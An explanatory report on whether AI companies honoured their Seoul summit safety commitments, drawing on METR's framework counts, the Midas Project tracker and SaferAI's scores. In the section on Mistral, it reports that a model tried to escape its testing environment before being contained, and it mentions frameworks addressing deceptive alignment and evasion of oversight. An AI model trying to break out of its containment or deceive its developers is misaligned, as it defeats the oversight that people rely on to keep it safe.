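# Did AI Companies Keep Their Summit Safety Promises? The Verdicts by the Paris and Delhi Summits

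## What AI companies promised at Seoul and when it fell due

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises that AI companies made to governments about severe risks from their most capable models. Sixteen companies agreed to them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, and four more had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it will assess and limit those risks, and to act on it. The frameworks were due by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The voluntary-commitment model means governing AI through public promises like these, with no legal duty or penalty. The Seoul commitments are a workable test of that model because they have a written text and a deadline.

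### The four summits

The UK convened the first summit in the series at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023 to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight governments signed a non-binding declaration there. Four leading developers also agreed to open their models to the UK's AI Safety Institute, a state testing body, before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to provide this access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

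South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit, mostly online, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its purpose was to continue the safety work and add innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, as the law firm Freshfields explained in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024).

France and India co-chaired the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its aims were wider than those of the earlier summits. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists three: broad access to safe and reliable AI, a smaller environmental footprint, and effective and inclusive global governance. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the signatory Inflection AI, had said at Seoul that he looked forward to discussing the company's framework alongside other companies in France. The ministry's programme outline includes a "Trust in AI" theme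 but no item for reviewing the companies' frameworks.

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, aiming to turn global discussion of AI into results for development. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, noted that it was the first of the series in the Global South. Other dates for the summit also appear. The declaration's heading gives 18 and 19 February, and the agenda in the Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) put the leaders' plenary on the 19th, within a five-day programme.

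### What the text contains

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the document, opens with the promise to publish a framework, then groups eight numbered commitments under three outcomes. The first outcome is that companies identify, assess and manage risks effectively (commitments I to V). The second is accountability (VI), and the third is transparency to outsiders, including governments (VII and VIII).

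In Commitment I, companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should consider what a model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work. It should also consider outside evaluations, again "as appropriate".

Under commitment II, the company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. The company then checks whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitors how close it is to doing so. It should explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. It may base a threshold on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the context of use, as long as someone can assess whether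 a model has crossed it.

In commitment III, each company promised to describe how it will identify and put in place mitigations that keep risk below its thresholds. The commitment's two examples are changing how a system behaves and strong security for unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model, which would let a thief run it).

Commitment IV requires companies to have explicit processes for when a model reaches a threshold. A company may continue developing and deploying the model only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. This halt commitment is the strongest in the document, but it depends entirely on the thresholds companies set under commitment II. A company that sets its threshold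 very high, or describes it vaguely, will rarely or never have to halt anything.

In commitment V, the last part of Outcome 1, the companies promised to take account of emerging standards and science and to keep investing in their ability to carry out the earlier commitments.

Commitment VI matters a good deal for later verdicts because it commits the companies to adhering to Commitments I to V. They also promise internal governance to make that happen, with assigned roles and responsibilities, enough resources, and continuous review.

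Under commitment VII, companies agree to be transparent with the public about how they carry out commitments I to VI. Under commitment VIII, they agree to explain how outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society take part in judging how risky their models are, whether their safety frameworks are adequate, and whether they adhere to those frameworks.

The companies also affirmed a list of current best practices, separate from the numbered commitments. These include red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully) by staff and outsiders, rewards for third parties who find vulnerabilities, tools that let users recognise AI-generated audio and images, and public reporting of what models can and cannot do.

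### Who agreed to it

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen original signatories. Ten are North American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI, Inflection AI and Cohere. The other six are Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

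On 7 February 2025, the Friday before the Paris summit opened, the UK government added four companies to its list of signatories. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. The last two are Chinese and raised the number of Chinese signatories from one to three. DeepSeek, whose low-cost model had just caused Nvidia's share price to fall, was not on the list. In December 2024, it and sixteen other Chinese firms had signed a separate domestic pledge with similar language, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported.

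Some later studies calculate shares from the sixteen companies that made the commitments in May 2024, while others use all twenty, including those that joined later. Two studies can therefore list the same companies as having published a framework and still report different shares.

### What was due by Paris

Only the framework has a due date. The companies promised to publish it "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, treats 10 February 2025, the summit's opening day, as the deadline. The text sets no separate date for companies that joined later, so read literally, it gave the four newcomers a weekend to publish. Magic already had a policy in place, but it would be harsh to call the other three late on 10 February in the same sense as a company that had almost nine months.

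What the framework had to contain by that date is less clear. According to the UK government's announcement, the frameworks would cover how companies measure risks, when severe risks would become intolerable, and what companies would do to stay below that level, which corresponds to commitments I to IV. But commitment VIII refers in passing to the safety framework "as described under I-VI", which adds continued investment and internal governance. On that reading, a framework with good thresholds would still have been incomplete at Paris if it didn't say who inside the company was responsible for them.

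The remaining promises are open-ended. For as long as a company builds frontier models, it has to assess each new one, keep investing, follow its own framework and report on how it does so. The commitment to halt has no due date either. It applies only if a developer cannot bring a model's risk below the threshold, and a company could go years without facing that situation. The Paris summit in February 2025 was therefore a deadline only for publishing frameworks. Observers could check whether a framework existed and read it, but many were too new to have governed a single release. By the Delhi summit a year later, there was more conduct to examine.

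### Wording that makes judgment hard

The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight commitments. It qualifies the promises to assess risk before and during training, use outside evaluations, seek home governments' input on thresholds, and share confidential detail with governments. The text doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate, and in practice the company does. A company that set its thresholds without consulting any government therefore hasn't clearly breached the commitments.

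The verbs are similarly loose. Companies "will" set out thresholds, but those thresholds "should" come with an explanation and examples. A framework without examples breaks the promise only if the reader takes "should" as a requirement.

A company may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Computer Weekly noted this limit at the time. Both exceptions are partly reasonable. A detailed account of how a model could help someone make a weapon, for example, is itself dangerous. But the company alone weighs commercial harm against public benefit, and outsiders cannot check its judgment without seeing what it withheld. The companies also promised to share more detail with "trusted actors", including their home governments, but the public cannot tell whether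 they did.

The companies' risk thresholds are hard to compare because companies and governments did not agree on a common, precise definition, as Tech Monitor pointed out. According to Freshfields, 27 countries and the EU said on the summit's second day that they aimed to develop shared thresholds before the French summit, citing help in acquiring chemical or biological weapons and evasion of human oversight as examples of severe risk. The company commitments do not depend on that work, and each signatory set its own thresholds.

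The commitments apply only to frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A signatory whose models trail the leaders could therefore argue that it has nothing to assess. It would be harder to argue that it owed no framework, because all the listed organisations promised to publish one, regardless of how advanced their models are.

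Finally, companies may change their approach as the science develops, as long as they announce the change publicly and give reasons. A weaker second version of a framework is therefore not automatically a broken promise, though it comes much closer to one if the company doesn't explain the change.

The text names no body to check compliance and sets no penalty for noncompliance. It also does not require external verification, meaning a check by someone outside the company with enough access to test whether its claims are true. Commitment VIII comes closest, but it only requires a company to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in checking its adherence, so a company that said none were would have satisfied it.

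Supporters of the commitments knew this. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them in the government's announcement but added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Computer Weekly asked the UK technology ministry whether voluntary promises would be enough, given the trouble over access to models after Bletchley, and a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". There was no official checker, so only watchdogs and researchers who chose to do the work judged whether companies kept their promises.

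### Four meanings of follow-through

On the day of the announcement, Stein-Perlman (2024), in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, called the pledge more real than almost any other kind of commitment. He also complained that people discussed which companies had a plan but paid almost no attention to what companies' existing safety policies said or whether the companies followed them. His complaint combines several meanings of "follow-through", which are worth separating because each kind of study answers a different question.

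1. Did the company publish a framework? Counting answers this. METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models, keeps a public list, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) put the number at twelve companies out of twenty in December 2025. A count carries no judgment of content. On METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the list itself, a note warns readers not to take inclusion as an endorsement.
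2. Does the document contain what the company promised? To find out, someone has to set it beside the wording of the commitments, clause by clause. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, did this with its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which it released just after the Paris deadline.
3. Is the document any good? A framework can have a threshold, a mitigation and a halting rule, as promised, and still be too vague to constrain anyone. Researchers who score frameworks against standards of risk management address this question. Expert panels do too, though they usually grade a company's wider safety practice along with its documents.
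4. Does the company obey it? Only studies of conduct can answer that, by comparing what a company did when it trained and released a model with what it had said it would do. This is the hardest of the four to settle from outside, since the company holds most of the evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) concludes that, without more specific and binding commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have little basis for judging whether current practices are adequate.

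## How many companies published a safety framework

By December 2025, ten months after the Paris deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework. Six had published nothing. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents that METR does not count as frameworks for severe risks. These figures come from METR's running list, and published counts differ mostly because people read that list differently.

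### METR's list at two dates

In an early 2025 version of the list, METR counted eleven companies with a framework and seven without. By December 2025, xAI had replaced its draft with a finished document, and METR had moved Nvidia to the group with a framework. No other company changed groups.

| METR's grouping | Original sixteen signatories | Later four signatories | Early 2025 | December 2025 |
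|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (a draft in early 2025) | Magic; Nvidia (after the early version) | 11 | 12 |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax; Nvidia (early version only) | 7 | 6 |
| Set apart | IBM, Samsung | none | 2 | 2 |

The early version is undated. It has all twenty signatories, so it is no older than 7 February 2025, when the UK government added the last four. It most likely dates from between 20 February and 26 March. It includes xAI's draft, and the copy that METR linked to in March has 20 February in its file name. It lacks Nvidia's framework, which is included in the 26 March edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of the published documents. But a file name can mark a revision, so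 xAI may have released a first draft in time for Paris. The list is therefore evidence of the position around the deadline, not on 10 February itself.

METR had to decide whether to count IBM and Samsung. IBM summarised its existing governance practices without setting out how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. Yet in a footnote to the March report, METR described both as "similar documents" published in response to the Seoul commitments. Cohere, which METR does count, wrote a framework about risks to its business customers, such as malware, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Depending on how strictly they define a safety framework, readers could remove Cohere from the top row or add IBM.

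### How the share changes

Ten of the original sixteen signatories had a framework in early 2025, if xAI's draft counts. Four had no document, and two had documents that METR treated separately. The share for the whole group depends on whether the total is sixteen or twenty companies and whether drafts and partial documents count.

| What counts as a framework | Early 2025, of 16 | Early 2025, of 20 | December 2025, of 16 | December 2025, of 20 |
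|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished frameworks only | 9 (56%) | 10 (50%) | 10 (63%) | 12 (60%) |
| Finished frameworks and xAI's draft | 10 (63%) | 11 (55%) | 10 (63%) | 12 (60%) |
| All of these, plus IBM and Samsung | 12 (75%) | 13 (65%) | 12 (75%) | 14 (70%) |

A writer could therefore have accurately reported any share from half to three quarters in early 2025. Ten of sixteen is the fairest single figure for judging the Paris deadline, because those sixteen companies had almost nine months to write something. The count drops to nine without xAI's draft, and there is a good case for excluding it, because xAI described thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to manage risk, which falls short of a policy. OpenAI's framework was also labelled provisional ("Beta") at the time, but OpenAI was already rating its models against it.

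Twelve of twenty is the better count for December 2025, because by then MiniMax and 01.AI had been signatories for ten months, longer than the original companies had before their deadline.

### Reconciling the figures in circulation

Several sources give the number twelve but describe it differently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* that the number of companies with frameworks "more than doubled in 2025", to at least twelve. They name the same twelve companies as METR. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* also covers twelve developers.

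The number of companies with a published safety framework more than doubled in 2025, but all of the growth came in the first three months, around the Paris summit. METR's March report listed twelve companies, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025), dated 9 December, still listed twelve, so no company without a framework in late March had published one by December. This timing fits the idea that the deadline prompted companies to publish, but doesn't prove it on its own.

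Another version is that twelve companies "published or updated" frameworks during 2025. This phrase covers updates as well as new frameworks, and it describes activity over a year, whereas METR counts how many companies have a framework at all, so the two numbers can differ. METR's list appears to run in order of first publication, so its first five entries, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Naver, are probably the five companies that had frameworks before 2025. In December METR recorded no update for Magic or Naver, which would leave ten companies that published or updated during the year.

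Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) reported in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that eight of the twenty signatories had failed to honour their commitment to publish. These are the eight that METR's December count left out: the six companies that had published nothing, plus IBM and Samsung. They include the three Chinese signatories, although the paper's wording could be read as meaning eight in addition to those three. "Failed" is fair for the six, but for IBM and Samsung it depends on whether their documents are close enough to what they promised to count.

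An article on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, wrongly reports that twelve of the sixteen original signatories had published a framework by December 2024, or 75% compliance. If the total more than doubled to reach twelve in 2025, at most five companies had a framework at the end of 2024. One of those was probably Magic, which was not among the sixteen, so about four of the original signatories had published. The article seems to combine METR's later total with the earlier number of signatories. Longterm Wiki also says that twenty companies had published by December 2025, but twenty is the number that had promised to.

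### Who was missing

Six signatories had published no safety framework by December 2025: Mistral, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute. They all broke the same promise, but the consequences vary a good deal depending on what each company builds and how it releases it. As a rough guide, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) included Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) among the nine leading developers it graded, but not the other four.

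Mistral's absence matters most because it publishes the weights of many of its models, so anyone can download, modify and run them. On 29 October 2026 it released the weights of Large 4, a model it promotes for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported that Large 4 had placed in the top five of an independent index of how well models fix security flaws. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, acknowledged that once a model like this is out, "it's impossible to contain access", according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*.

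A company that runs its model as an online service can restrict it if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected. Once a developer releases downloadable weights, as Mistral does, it can no longer do this. A public risk threshold written in advance therefore matters more for Mistral than for most signatories.

Mistral tested the model. It gave governments and corporate users access before the public release, and Stock told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment but that the company had contained it, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*. That is some of the work the Seoul commitments call for, but Mistral has not published which test result would have stopped the release.

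Much the same concern applies to Zhipu, which also releases downloadable models. Its models are offered outside China too. In August 2026, Mistral began offering Zhipu's GLM 5.3 to its customers.

None of the three Chinese signatories published a framework, though they do face some safety requirements. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required providers of public-facing generative AI that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The domestic pledge of December 2024 also covers testing before and after release, and a July 2025 revision added a promise to assess misuse "in frontier fields". But Zhang and colleagues point out that the government rules mainly concern content and security, not catastrophic risk. They also cite a survey by Concordia AI, a social enterprise, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers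 had published results of risk evaluations. A Chinese signatory may therefore do a fair amount of testing without telling the public what level of danger it would refuse to accept, which a framework was meant to do.

Less depends on Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute if their models trail the leaders, though both still owed a framework.

The count also omits developers that never signed the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework at two of them, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. Neither broke a Seoul promise, but even if all twenty signatories had published frameworks, these two companies would not have been covered.

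### Whether anyone has published since

When the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, Z.ai still had no published framework. The institute recommended that Mistral "publish a full safety framework and governance structure". The word "full" suggests that Mistral may have published something shorter, but not a document that would satisfy the Seoul promise. No framework from either company had come to light by December 2026. METR's December 2025 list is the latest firm evidence on MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute, so one of them may have published a framework since.

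Mistral objected to the institute's ranking. It told the news agency AFP that the method penalises open-weight models (those with downloadable weights) and that the company complies with the EU's AI Act, according to La Gazette France's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. The objection may be a fair criticism of the ranking, but it does little to answer the finding that the document is missing, because companies that release weights made the same promise as everyone else.

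Mistral has signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The code, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, providers of models with systemic risk (the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models) commit to having a "Safety and Security Framework" before putting such a model on the market. If Large 4 falls into that category, Mistral should have one. But an internal framework doesn't fulfil a promise to publish, and signing the code is not evidence that Mistral has made its framework public.

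Any new framework from 2026 onwards would also be harder to interpret. Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so a company may publish one only because the law requires it. The December 2025 count is therefore the last fairly clean measure of what the voluntary promise achieved.

### What the count leaves out

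Counting the published frameworks gives each one the same weight. METR's *Common Elements* report partly corrects for this by recording which of nine components each framework contains, but it doesn't grade how well a company wrote each one.

| Component | Frameworks with it, March 2025 | Frameworks with it, December 2025 | Companies without it, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
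| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 11 | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
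| Accountability | 10 | 12 | none |
| Process for updating the policy | 12 | 12 | none |

Every company explained how it would update its policy, but far fewer said when they would stop developing a model. Only six of the twenty signatories had capability thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and G42. That is half the number that published a framework. Not every omission breaches the Seoul text, which lets companies base thresholds on something other than capabilities. But a framework with no conditions for halting is hard to reconcile with the commitment to halt.

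Even this inventory involves interpretation. Between March and December, METR began crediting Nvidia with conditions for halting development and Cohere with safeguards on deployed models, although its list records no update to either framework. Most likely, METR read the same text differently the second time. The changes for xAI are easier to explain because the company had replaced its draft, though the finished document still describes procedures that xAI "may utilize".

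The count also doesn't reflect revisions. By late 2026, METR listed nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from September 2023 onwards. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, but it still counted as a company with a published framework.

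## Whether the documents met the promise at the Paris deadline

Ten of the sixteen original signatories failed to meet at least one part of the Seoul promise by the Paris deadline, according to the Midas Project. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Tyler Johnston, the group's executive director, published the underlying report card, the Seoul Commitment Tracker, on 10 February 2025 as the summit opened. The group announced these totals nine days later.

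### How the tracker worked

The tracker covers the sixteen original signatories but not the four later ones. The Midas Project judged whether each company had publicly fulfilled each component of the promise and gave each company a letter grade. Johnston meant the grade to reflect the quality of the written policy as well as compliance and, where he had evidence, how the company had put the policy into practice.

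A single letter grade for all of this is hard to interpret, because a company with a poor grade may have written a bad framework or none at all. The verdicts on each component are more useful for judging whether companies kept the promise, because they compare what a company published with what it had agreed to.

The announcement's main finding, that ten companies "failed to publicly fulfill every component", could mean that they missed one component or all of them. According to ITU's fuller breakdown of the tracker's results, six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly complied and six had fallen short. The ten are therefore the four that partly complied and the six that fell short. The breakdown also means that six companies fulfilled every component but got no better than a B-.

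### Ten published and ten failed

By METR's count, ten of the same sixteen companies had published a framework around the deadline, if xAI's draft is included. These are not the same ten that failed, but with only sixteen companies in total, at least four must have published a framework and still failed.

The table below combines the two results, with totals from METR's list and the tracker. The split within each row is an inference that assumes every company that fulfilled all the components had a framework on METR's list.

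| | Fulfilled every component | Missed at least one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework on METR's list | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| No framework on METR's list | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 10 | 16 |

The assumption is safe for Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute, which had published nothing, and a little less safe for IBM and Samsung, whose documents METR set apart. The six F grades probably went to these six companies, but the matching numbers don't prove it.

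Two of the four companies that published documents but failed to meet the promise are Meta and xAI, both of which the Midas Project named. The other two are harder to identify, but Naver and Cohere are plausible candidates because they were the only others among the ten whose frameworks METR found to have no capability thresholds. This is weak evidence, since the Seoul text allows other kinds of threshold.

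xAI failed to meet the promise. Critics said its draft lacked specific mitigations and applied only to models not yet in development, according to TipRanks' *xAI misses deadline for AI safety framework amidst criticism*. If so, the draft didn't cover any model that xAI was already building or selling, whereas the Seoul commitments cover frontier models throughout their life. xAI then set itself a deadline of 10 May 2025 to finish the document and missed that too, according to monitoring by the Midas Project reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025). xAI (2026) groups the behaviour it tests for, in the June 2026 version of its finished framework, into potential for abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and capabilities with both harmful and legitimate uses.

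Meta's failure is harder to explain, because its framework had the capability thresholds and halting conditions that METR looked for. The Midas Project's announcement doesn't specify which component Meta missed, though its general complaint about vague thresholds may be part of the reason.

### What the policies covered and where they were vague

The Midas Project did credit many of the companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing dangers that safety experts had warned about, such as the use of AI in biological weapons and cyberattacks. They also covered the risks of models acting autonomously and of deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others.

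The Midas Project found that all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had set vague and incomplete thresholds for how much risk is too much.

In Meta's framework, for example, the thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* pointed out that "uniquely" has no clear meaning. If a rival's model could also help design a biological weapon, or if a small group of human experts could design one unaided, Meta might argue that its own model had not crossed the threshold. The word has a reasonable purpose, since withholding a model does little good when an equally dangerous one is freely available. But it means that outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold without knowing what everyone else's models can do.

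The same analysis objected that a model crossed the threshold only if it had "all" of the capabilities needed for an attack. A model that gave decisive help with one difficult step would therefore fall short, even if the attacker could manage the other steps alone. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly criticized the cyberattack thresholds as very high and the mitigations, so far as Meta described them, as unpromising.

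Even Anthropic, which had the best grade, had thresholds that a close reader struggled to follow. Its policy links dangerous capabilities to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). About three months after launching the tracker, Johnston, posting as tylerjohnston on the forum LessWrong, examined a threshold called AI R&D-4, for models that can do the work of a junior remote researcher. He noted that people called it an ASL-4 threshold although it required only the ASL-3 safeguards Anthropic already had in place. As he read it, a model that crossed the threshold would trigger no new security or deployment protections, though Anthropic would have to make a case that the risk from misalignment (the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) was under control. He wanted a lower threshold so that the company could practise applying its policy before it had a model that powerful.

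### Two escape clauses

Johnston also criticised two qualifications in the frameworks that Meta and Google released around the deadline.

For a model in its highest risk category, "critical", Meta promised to restrict access to a small number of experts and to protect the model from hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Johnston argued that the words "commercially practicable" reduce the promise to doing what suits the company, which it would do anyway.

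The clause is narrower than his criticism might suggest. The passage quoted in Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* shows that the clause qualifies the security protections, while the promise to stop development is separate. In version 1.1 of the framework, Meta wrote that if it could not mitigate a critical risk, "we will stop development", with no reference to cost. The clause therefore weakens what Meta offered on mitigations under commitment III, but not the halt under commitment IV. It still matters because someone could steal and use the weights of a halted model.

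Google's qualification is much broader. The company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It reasoned that some safeguards do far less good for society unless every company uses them. If one company spends heavily on guarding a dangerous model and a rival offers an equally dangerous one for download, an attacker can use the rival's. This is a good argument for rules that bind the whole industry, but in a safety framework it gives Google grounds to set the protocols aside whenever competitors do less, and some competitors almost always will.

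The Seoul text does not let companies abandon their promises if others are doing worse or if keeping them is bad for business, two possibilities Johnston asked about. Its commercial exception covers only disclosure, and a rival's weaker safeguards are not a scientific development that would justify a change of approach.

### Whether a conditional policy can keep an unconditional promise

A framework that the company will apply only under certain conditions can arguably still meet the promise. Companies only had to publish a framework by Paris, and a document can contain everything the Seoul text asks for while also stating those conditions. If a company would drop its safeguards under competitive pressure, the public is also better off knowing that in advance than reading an unconditional promise the company won't keep.

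Some conditions are also unavoidable. No company can promise security that is technically impossible, and a policy that claimed otherwise would be less credible. The halt commitment already covers cases where adequate security is impossible. On this reading, Meta's clause is tolerable provided the halt also applies when adequate security costs too much. If Meta could instead continue with weaker protection, the clause would defeat the commitment.

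This defence works less well for Google, because Google's condition covered the protocols as a whole, while the promise of adherence in commitment VI doesn't depend on what competitors do. Google could therefore meet the deadline by publishing the document, then break the promise later by invoking the condition. Johnston took a similar view of both companies' wording. He didn't regard policies like these as commitments, though he said he would accept them as statements of intent if the companies labelled them that way, and he thought they might help lawmakers turn the standards into law.

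Both companies have since changed their wording. In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed the statement that its adoption might depend on others from version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It kept the argument that safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection, and version 3.1 has the same passage. The policy now presents other organisations' conduct as affecting how well Google's safeguards will work, rather than as a condition for Google to act. This change, made about seven months after the deadline, brings the policy closer to what Google promised at Seoul.

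Meta's changes are mixed. In version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the successor to the document that the Midas Project graded, the thresholds depend on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to an attack, which answers the objection to "uniquely". Meta also promised to publish a report with each frontier release, covering its risk assessment, test results, safeguards and reasons for deploying the model, and it made named executive roles responsible for the process. But where Meta used to promise a halt, it now says only that it will "implement the measures" in a table. Those measures may still include a halt, and elsewhere Meta wrote that it would develop or deploy a model posing such risks when safeguards are in place and validated, which implies waiting until then. Still, the promise is less direct than it was. The Future of Life Institute was warning at the time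 that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### How much weight the verdict can bear

Johnston concluded that both compliance and quality were "much worse than I would have hoped". He tested the frameworks against two common arguments for them. One is that companies will compete to be the safest to win talent and public trust, but he saw little urgency or rigour. The other is that companies will try different safety practices, and governments can then write the best ones into law. He found that the policies differed mostly in how vague they were, which would leave lawmakers little to choose from.

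He also asked readers not to take the grades too seriously and to treat them as "one opinionated take". That is sensible advice for the grades, but it applies less to the rest of the tracker, because anyone can check whether a company published a document by the deadline and whether the document contains a halting rule or a clause like Google's. The companies promised to publish, so public texts are the right evidence for most of this. One careful reader at a small organisation can establish these facts about as well as a large institute could.

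Turning those facts into a grade takes much more judgment. An assessor has to decide how vague a threshold can be before it stops counting, and how far a good section on biological weapons makes up for a weak one on security. Another assessor could reasonably give Anthropic a C or a B+ for the same text. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) had proposed common criteria for governments, academics and civil society to use five months before the deadline. If several assessors used the same criteria and agreed, their grades would deserve more confidence than one person's.

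A separate reading by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, lends some support. MIRI examined five documents, including Google's and Meta's February 2025 frameworks, and concluded in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that the companies' mechanisms "leave dangerous gaps". But MIRI compared the documents with risk assessment in mature fields, a higher standard than the Seoul text, and both groups want companies to do more about safety. Their agreement makes it more likely that the weaknesses are real, but doesn't show that any particular company broke its promise.

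Outside readers could see only what companies published. A company with a vague public threshold might have precise internal ones, and a well-written policy may have little effect on the people training the models.

Johnston invited corrections and planned to update the tracker as companies released or revised their policies, so the February 2025 totals may differ from those in later versions. No graded company is known to have replied publicly. An explanation from Meta would have been especially useful, since the Midas Project's announcement did not make clear why Meta failed.

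## How the frameworks score against risk management standards

SaferAI, a risk management non-profit, scored the twelve published frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. The study, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first appeared in December 2025, and SaferAI revised it in March 2026. Its test is much harder than the Midas Project's tracker, and a company could keep every promise it made at Seoul and still score low. But several of the reasons for the low scores also affect whether outsiders could tell that a company had broken a promise.

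### How the scoring works

SaferAI read only the frameworks, not the reports that companies publish with individual models. It reasoned that a framework is a lasting commitment, while a model report may describe something the company did only once. Its first ratings, in October 2024, covered all public documents, so they aren't comparable with the later scores. SaferAI had switched to frameworks and 65 criteria by July 2025, when Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported on its ratings.

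Each of the 65 criteria has a weight and belongs to one of four dimensions, which count equally towards the overall score. SaferAI scored every company on every criterion, 780 scores in all, and published the quotations and reasoning behind each score and suggestions for improvement. The possible scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the practice, and a commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider".

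One researcher first scored three dimensions and another scored governance. Two colleagues then reviewed all the scores for consistency. This is more careful than one person's report card, though reviewing existing scores is a weaker test than scoring separately and comparing the results. SaferAI also disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

### The scores

Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) scored well above G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and Nvidia 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%.

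SaferAI also calculated that a company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

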